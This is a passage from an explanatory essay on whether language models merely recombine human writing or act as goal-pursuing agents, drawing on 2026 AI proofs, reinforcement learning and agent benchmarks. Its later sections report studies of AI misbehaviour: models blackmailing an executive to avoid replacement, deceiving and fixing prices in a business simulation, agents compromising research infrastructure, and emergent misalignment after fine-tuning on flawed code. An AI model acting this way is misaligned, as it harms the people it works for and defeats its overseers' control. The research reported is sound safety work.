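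Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in solar systems it hadn't been trained on.

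Next they fine-tuned the network to give the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its answers for the other points were poor. To find out what rule the network was following, they fine-tuned it on thousands more solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems the result was

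F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which makes no sense as physics and doesn't even mention distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them wrong. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

Experiments with the board game Othello give some evidence of what such models learn. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games, and the networks nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with the wrong pieces that still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded predicting moves, which did not require an accurate board.

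Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and, for ten of them, a number that was the force. A solver who suspected gravity could calculate the force at any other point by multiplying one of these numbers by its squared distance from the sun, then dividing by the squared distance at the other point. Most of the models' answers were poor, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. The test was small, with five solar systems, the prompt didn't mention forces, and the models are now old. The results do suggest that those models could fail to apply a law unprompted even when it was in their training text.

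In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for positions on opposite sides of the sun. Even after training, the codes reflected the true positions only roughly, so the network couldn't represent distances accurately enough to use a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

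They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but under Newton's law they are enough to work out the next one. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

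This reply shows that networks of this type can represent the right physics. It leaves open whether they would find it unaided, because Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they chose a restriction that suits it, and they knew to look for the force. They showed that the force can be read from inside the network, but they didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network uses the right law on a new task. Running that test on the network that is given two positions would do much to settle the question.

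### What a pretrained model owes to its sources

The tracing studies support the Anthology framing on where a pretrained model's abilities come from. The influential documents are mostly ones that a person would also find useful, such as worked examples, code and stories about characters in a similar position. The studies give much less support to the image of a library that lends out passages, because the models often seem to combine a method from many documents and apply it to numbers that may appear in none of them. Some of a model's early training may not require ordinary human writing. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that models learn language, code and mathematics better when they first train on abstract, structured data.

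The origin of an ability therefore only loosely limits how a model can use it. A general method for solving equations works on equations nobody has written down, and a general pattern of how characters avoid death can appear in an assistant's reply about its own shutdown. The orbit experiment gives reason to doubt that a model will learn the laws behind the patterns in a record through prediction alone. But neither that experiment nor the tracing studies covered what a model learns later by trial and error, which may have no source document.

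## The mathematical proofs of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test of the Anthology framing because no document contains their answers. The tracing studies showed that when a model finds the slope of a line, it draws on what people have written about the method. In 2026, however, AI systems produced the first proofs for some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Anyone who regards AI as an interface to existing knowledge has to explain how it could produce proofs that nobody knew.

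### From May to December

In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) dealt with ten research problems whose setters already had solutions. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved an open conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, an early version of its next model solved or advanced ten more open problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens, as OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

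In September, OpenAI's agents produced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, relays OpenAI's account that about 10,000 agents working at once found it in 88 hours and took another 17 to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same problem, has questioned whether his private sessions with OpenAI's software informed the result.

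On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

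In one of the October results, OpenAI's model proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved such a bound for any number below 1. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by roughly x^θ at most. For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹ if θ is 7/8, and 10¹² if θ is 1/2.

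On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

Two weeks later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture, as Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* explains, is that the four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth structure. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes the "exotic" spheres that refute it. Such a sphere can be stretched into the ordinary one without tearing, but doing so always creates a crease somewhere. Most experts already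 thought the conjecture was false, but nobody had found a counterexample.

These successes were part of a broader rise in solved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people together had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

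### One proof in detail

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture best shows what a model took from the record and what it added, because nine mathematicians have analyzed it. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. Erdős did better in 1946 with a square grid, in which one distance can occur in many directions. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a step of 1 across and 8 up covers a distance of √65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. Swapping the two numbers and changing their signs gives 16 such steps. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each of these steps length 1, so every point far enough from the edge has 16 others exactly one unit away.

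There are so many steps because 65 is the product of 5 and 13, two primes that split in the Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1). 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each prime and multiplying them gives four numbers, and rotating those by quarter turns gives 16. Including 17, which also splits, doubles the total to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow faster and faster to hold them. Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, for some constant c. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent must shrink to zero for every arrangement.

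OpenAI's model found arrangements for which it doesn't. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Replace the Gaussian integers, which have degree 2, with a number system of degree 2f, where f can be as large as we like. Each number in the system corresponds to a list of f complex numbers. In systems of the right type, if one entry in the list has length 1, they all do.
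2. Pick a system in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. If we use each pair k times, there are k + 1 ways to divide those uses between its two members, and so (k + 1)^f combinations in all.
3. Sort the combinations into classes, because most of them don't correspond to a number in the system. There are at most r^(2f) classes, where r doesn't depend on f, so one class contains at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f combinations. Comparing the members of that class with one another yields as many numbers of length 1. These are the steps, and a large k makes them plentiful.
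4. Collect the numbers whose entries all lie inside a disc of fixed size, allowing fractions with a fixed denominator, and plot only the first entry of each. These are the points.

The number of points and the average number of partners now both grow exponentially with f. Suppose there were n = 100^f points with 2^f partners each. Because 2 is about 100^0.15, each point would have about n^0.15 partners, however large f became. In the simplified proof, the extra exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it stays the same as n grows, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

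Nearly every ingredient was already in the literature:

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Getting many directions from the factors of primes | Erdős's grid |
| Sorting combinations into classes to produce numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different question about number systems |
| Endless towers of systems in which r stays bounded | Golod and Shafarevich; later work on error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
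| Primes that split completely all the way up a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Letting the degree grow without limit to get more unit distances | None known |

The last row is the new step. In any single system, however large its degree, the number of steps grows more slowly than any power of n, so a mathematician who tried a few larger systems, called number fields, would have found no real improvement on Erdős. The model's notes include the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", because an enormous degree might produce counterexamples.

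Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists what a person would have needed to find this proof: time to spend on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, faith that larger number systems were worth exploring, and a good knowledge of class field theory, the branch of algebra that supplies the towers. Few people had all four. The mathematicians also improved the result. The model had used many different primes once each, and Will Sawin saw that using one prime many times would work.

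Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try every possible series. A machine can replace a 10-bit hint by trying 1,024 possibilities, but replacing a 30-bit hint would mean trying about a billion. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof were short. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit, though a surprising one, and "try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree" isn't much longer.

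This makes the model's success look like encyclopaedic knowledge combined with patience. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also reports that the model's patience stood out to the experts, but they had seen only an edited version of its reasoning, so they couldn't tell how many dead ends it had explored.

Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Some counterexamples are single objects that anyone can check. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes one, a function Alpöge found with Claude that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. But djbinder's count gives little support to the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results,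 compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Gowers had bet in May that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### Recombination at great scale

Other proofs also reused old tools on problems where nobody had thought to try them. When an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, the model skipped the steps everyone else had started with. It used a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

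The proof of the weak Riemann hypothesis also needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected it to. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). He told Georgia Tech, in *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, that he hadn't expected to see them in the proof. He and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed these techniques for a different problem.

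*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the widest survey, examined 38 of the 372 problems in the October release, chosen for their prominence. The model repeatedly applied established methods in new settings. For example, to settle a question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group F, it used a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a fixed distance. Other methods appeared to be new. The counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, which is about colouring networks, depends on an algebraic rule for which pairs of points to leave unconnected, and the survey found no precedent for this rule. The survey found no new foundational theory on the scale of the greatest human ones. Its findings are provisional because AI did the readings.

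Xie also found that the manuscripts use earlier work without acknowledging it. In one case, the summary of the model's reasoning cites an earlier work six times, but the finished paper never mentions it. A reader who judged originality by the bibliography would give the model too much credit.

Defenders of the Anthology framing can therefore say that people wrote nearly all the parts and the model put them together. This is largely true, and it is remarkable that stored knowledge makes such proofs possible. But choosing which parts to combine is hard. A field with 10,000 useful theorems has about 50 million pairs of them and 167 billion triples, nearly all of which lead nowhere. Picking the right ones is much of what mathematicians do, and we don't usually call their proofs library lookups. Brad DeLong's account suggests that recombination shows a model has no intelligence of its own, but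 by that reasoning most mathematicians would have none either.

The written record can also be misleading. Most written opinion on the unit distance problem favored Erdős's conjecture, so a system that merely reproduced the consensus would have tried to prove it. On other questions, the record contained no answer. Quanta Magazine reports that a language model found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, an object mathematicians had been trying to find or rule out since 1947.

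At least one model did not consult the record while it worked. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, an unreleased version of Claude built on decades of earlier research to raise the proven share of zeta zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The coordinating model ran for 54 hours and delegated the mathematics to copies of itself. According to Anthropic, it made no network requests, so whatever knowledge it brought to the problem came from its training.

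The full Riemann hypothesis was meant to be a stricter test. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof makes a new connection. It uses long chains of "theta lifts", which carry information from one kind of symmetric function to another, to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude worked out much of what followed, including how long the chains had to be. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics.

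Predictions about the limits of AI's progress have a poor record. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, and Tao had speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

### How a model learns from a checker

If a model has only learned to continue human text, its persistence against expert opinion is puzzling. It is less so if developers have also trained the model on problems with checkable answers, because a checker is indifferent to what experts believe. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, and a common version has five steps:

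1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A checker gives each attempt a mark, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average mark from each one.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in an above-average attempt becomes more likely and every token in a below-average attempt becomes less likely.
5. It moves on to another problem and starts again.

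Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average mark is 0.25, so the right attempts get an adjusted score of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The program strengthens whatever the two right attempts did. If all eight fail, every adjusted score is 0 and the model learns nothing.

The starting chance of success therefore matters a great deal. In a simplified version of training, a model solves one type of problem with probability p, and each round raises the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by p(1 − p), which is the slope of the average mark. A model that starts at 10 percent reaches 10.8 percent after one round and passes 90 percent after 27. One that starts at 0.1 percent needs about 1,000 rounds just to reach 10 percent, and one that starts at zero never improves. Real training is noisier, because a model with a 0.1 percent chance will fail all eight attempts 99 percent of the time.

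### Does training add ability?

Because the method can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does, it may add nothing that pretraining hadn't put there. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training by their success in k attempts, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k tries is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the chance is

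1 − (1 − p)^k

Before training, a model might have a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it might have a 90 percent chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, training would raise its score from 5 to 54 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model would solve almost all of the problems, while the trained model would solve only 60 percent.

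Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of questions, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The untrained models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training made existing ability easier to draw out and sometimes narrowed it, while learning from a stronger model's answers added new ability.

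When k is large, the untrained model can score well by lucky guessing. In the AIME, a mathematics competition often used in such tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the correct answers to the hardest questions, and found valid reasoning in most cases. Luck alone doesn't explain their result, but the training they studied was short by later standards.

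Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to stop it from settling too early on a few approaches. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On mathematics that the original could already do, the trained model's success over many attempts sometimes fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

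*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how both teams could be right. The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying one operation to the result of another. The model had to know the individual operations first, but it learned to combine them by trial and error, and could then handle longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. If something similar happens in mathematics, reinforcement learning can add the ability to combine what a model already knows.

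Pretraining is still important. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

The proofs of 2026 also show a limit of measuring ability by success in k attempts. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct choices, and an untrained model makes each one correctly half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance of each correct choice to 95 percent, the model will succeed about once in 170. If unlimited attempts are allowed, the untrained model would count as already having the proof, but so would a program that types random characters. Training makes the difference between failure and success within any number of attempts that someone could pay for.

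In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, code and science, and that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. People wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from, but they also supplied the axioms, the problems and the checker.

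### Unfamiliar games and ordinary research

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore called such a proof the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Williams mentions another possibility, that the abilities needed to prove such a theorem don't carry over to much outside mathematics and code.

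ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of transfer, using small games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

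A model can't look up the rules of a game that nobody has described, so these scores don't fit the Anthology framing well. Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise, but skill gained by practice doesn't come from the written record either. The scores also reflect the harness, the program around the model, as well as the model itself. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, did better when two settings let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its notes.

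The results are less impressive for ordinary research, which has no clear signal of success. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

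The Anthology framing predicts that models will reuse existing ideas. The unit distance proof also used mostly existing ideas, but it stood out because the system kept pursuing an unpopular one until it worked, rather than relying on a first attempt. The difference is probably that a proof either works or doesn't, so a system can discard its failures, while a research report can look finished when it has missed the point. If so, models will go furthest beyond the human record where someone can build a good checker, and remain closer to it elsewhere. That boundary can move, since Epoch's graders are also a kind of checker, though slow and expensive.

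### Solving and understanding

On September 11, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A difficult conjecture has been useful mainly because people who tried to prove it had to invent methods that others could use. If a machine supplies the proof and nobody learns the methods, the problem is solved without the gain in understanding that used to come with a proof.

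The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Romero (2026) observes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Reading it at one page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months.

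The distinction matters for the Anthology framing because humanity's shared knowledge is more than a list of true statements. Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis at once, having already worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers, but they can't yet apply the ideas in the proof to other problems. Until they can, the machine has added much more to what people know than to what they can do, and the new methods are available mainly to those who can run a similar machine.

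People have begun to close that gap. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, by the mathematician Olga Holtz (2026), reduces the argument to a short derivation that still lacks one essential bound. It appeared twelve days after Alpöge's announcement and builds on two earlier simplifications. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) reworks the October result in the Gaussian integers. Its result is much weaker, with 599/600 in place of OpenAI's 7/8, but its proof is easier for people to read. Another of OpenAI's papers used a machine-produced lemma to show that circuits with three layers of logic gates need a certain size. Xie found the lemma there and used it to extend the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers.

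## What models do when given goals and tools

Mathematics is an unusually easy place to pursue a goal because a proof either passes a checker or fails it. The Agent framing predicts more broadly that a capable system with a goal and tools will persist through obstacles, sometimes against its instructions. The Anthology framing predicts that the pursuit will fade once people stop prompting the system. By late 2026, there was a good deal of evidence about persistence but rather less about disobedience.

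### How much models finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finish research tasks from the company's staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate.

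Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded earlier in the year required at least one human intervention.

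Even so, the agents do a lot of work alone. In October they ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), more than anyone could watch.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. The company Scale and the Center for AI Safety built it from freelance projects in fields such as architecture, design and data analysis. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators count how many of the 240 projects the AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent, or 6 projects, to that standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, which had a stronger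 harness than earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent (about 99 projects) for the version released in November.

Long projects are a good test of persistence because errors compound. If a project takes 500 dependent steps and nothing corrects a mistake, a system would have to get 99.8 percent of its steps right to finish 41 percent of such projects. More likely, the models make plenty of mistakes and repair many of them. The Rundown AI mentions a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A system that keeps correcting its course towards a target is an agent by the predictive definition, regardless of who chose the target.

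The Anthology framing therefore seems wrong that a model's pursuit of a goal soon fades. But a person chose the goal in every one of these jobs, and Claude asked before deploying its fix. None of this work tests what happens when a model's goal conflicts with what people want.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* set up such a conflict. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company, along with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Explicit instructions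 against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

This looks like instrumental convergence, since a replaced model can't pursue its goal. But some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, so protecting the goal can't be the whole explanation.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained little except the threat and a means of resisting it, and the setup left the model few milder options. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this kind of research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls.

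In one version of Anthropic's experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed an executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. So it doesn't seem to have been playing along with what it thought was a test. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

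Later work showed that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. Francesca Gomez (2025) repeated the scenario with ten models and let them report concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39 percent of runs to about 1 percent. Anthropic reported almost no blackmail from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. However, that model's responses often included remarks that it appeared to be in a test, which makes the low rate harder to interpret.

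Models have also behaved badly in less theatrical settings. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The model had an ordinary commercial aim without the usual limits, and it faced no threat and found no scandalous emails. At least one serious incident has also occurred outside a simulation. Help Net Security reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

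### The assistant as a character

The models may have acted as they did partly because the blackmail scene reads like a story. Their training text includes many plots in which a threatened character finds a compromising secret and usually uses it. Grosse and colleagues had already linked an assistant's plea not to be shut down to the scene with Hal, the spaceship's computer.

Shanahan and his co-authors made the general argument in 2023, with their role-play account of chatbots. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic don't claim the idea is new, but they state it more precisely and collect the evidence. According to their "persona selection model", a network learns to simulate a huge variety of characters during pretraining. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this character.

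Claude models sometimes write as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* states that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

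In another example relevant to fears about hidden goals, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal, but paperclips are the standard example in writing about AI takeover, including Bostrom's. The opening sentence presupposed a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a likely one.

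### Bad advice and broad malice

The character account has been most successful at explaining a result that surprised many researchers. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by saying it wished to dominate humanity. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

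Marks and colleagues suggest that training the Assistant on an answer should make it more like the sort of person who would write that answer. This could explain why training on bad code leads to talk of domination, since someone who slips flaws into a customer's program may well be malicious.

The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a conscientious one to slip in a flaw. Each flawed program divides the odds by ten. After three programs the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. Either kind of programmer would provide it, so the odds don't change. In experiments, adding such a request to the training examples without changing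 the code prevented the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to treat all later training as an update of this kind.

Harmless training data can have a similar effect. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as was true in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names have no logical connection with the number of states, but the names and the number both fit a writer of that period.

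Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with other kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, one trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. The researchers asked each model 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the finance model 34.5 percent and the sports model 27.3 percent. The researchers also measured how training had changed the relative probability of the two answers in ten fixed pairs, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer. For every model, the probability had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs. The medical model had written these answers, so the other two had moved towards the same sort of response despite training on different subjects.

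However, the effect is fragile. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18 percent, plus or minus 8 points. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to suppress it. This is what we would expect if the bad training had mainly changed which character the model played and left the others intact.

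OpenAI's researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misaligned behaviour more than any other. It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) continued this research in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories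 about villains and domination.

The adjustments are the stronger part of this evidence, because the researchers changed a feature and saw the behaviour change too. Methods that link a model to particular documents have a mixed record, as the tracing studies showed. But the result fits work that Marks and colleagues cite, in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text produced worse-behaved assistants, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI produced better-behaved ones.

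On this account, the two framings describe the same system at different stages. The villain comes from human writing, as in the Anthology framing. Once training has selected him and a harness has given him an email account, the best way to predict his behaviour is to ask what he is trying to achieve, as in the Agent framing.

A model that is only playing a character can still be dangerous, because its actions cause the harm. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much damage as a real person under serious threat. A model's training data also describes more crimes than any criminal knows about, and a company may run thousands of copies of the model with the same character. Marks and colleagues expect the danger to come from ambition, paranoia or resentment, which people can recognise and have described at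 length, rather than from a goal that no human ever had. If the model has no aims beyond those of its character, this is better news than the alien aims that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

### Is anyone behind the mask?

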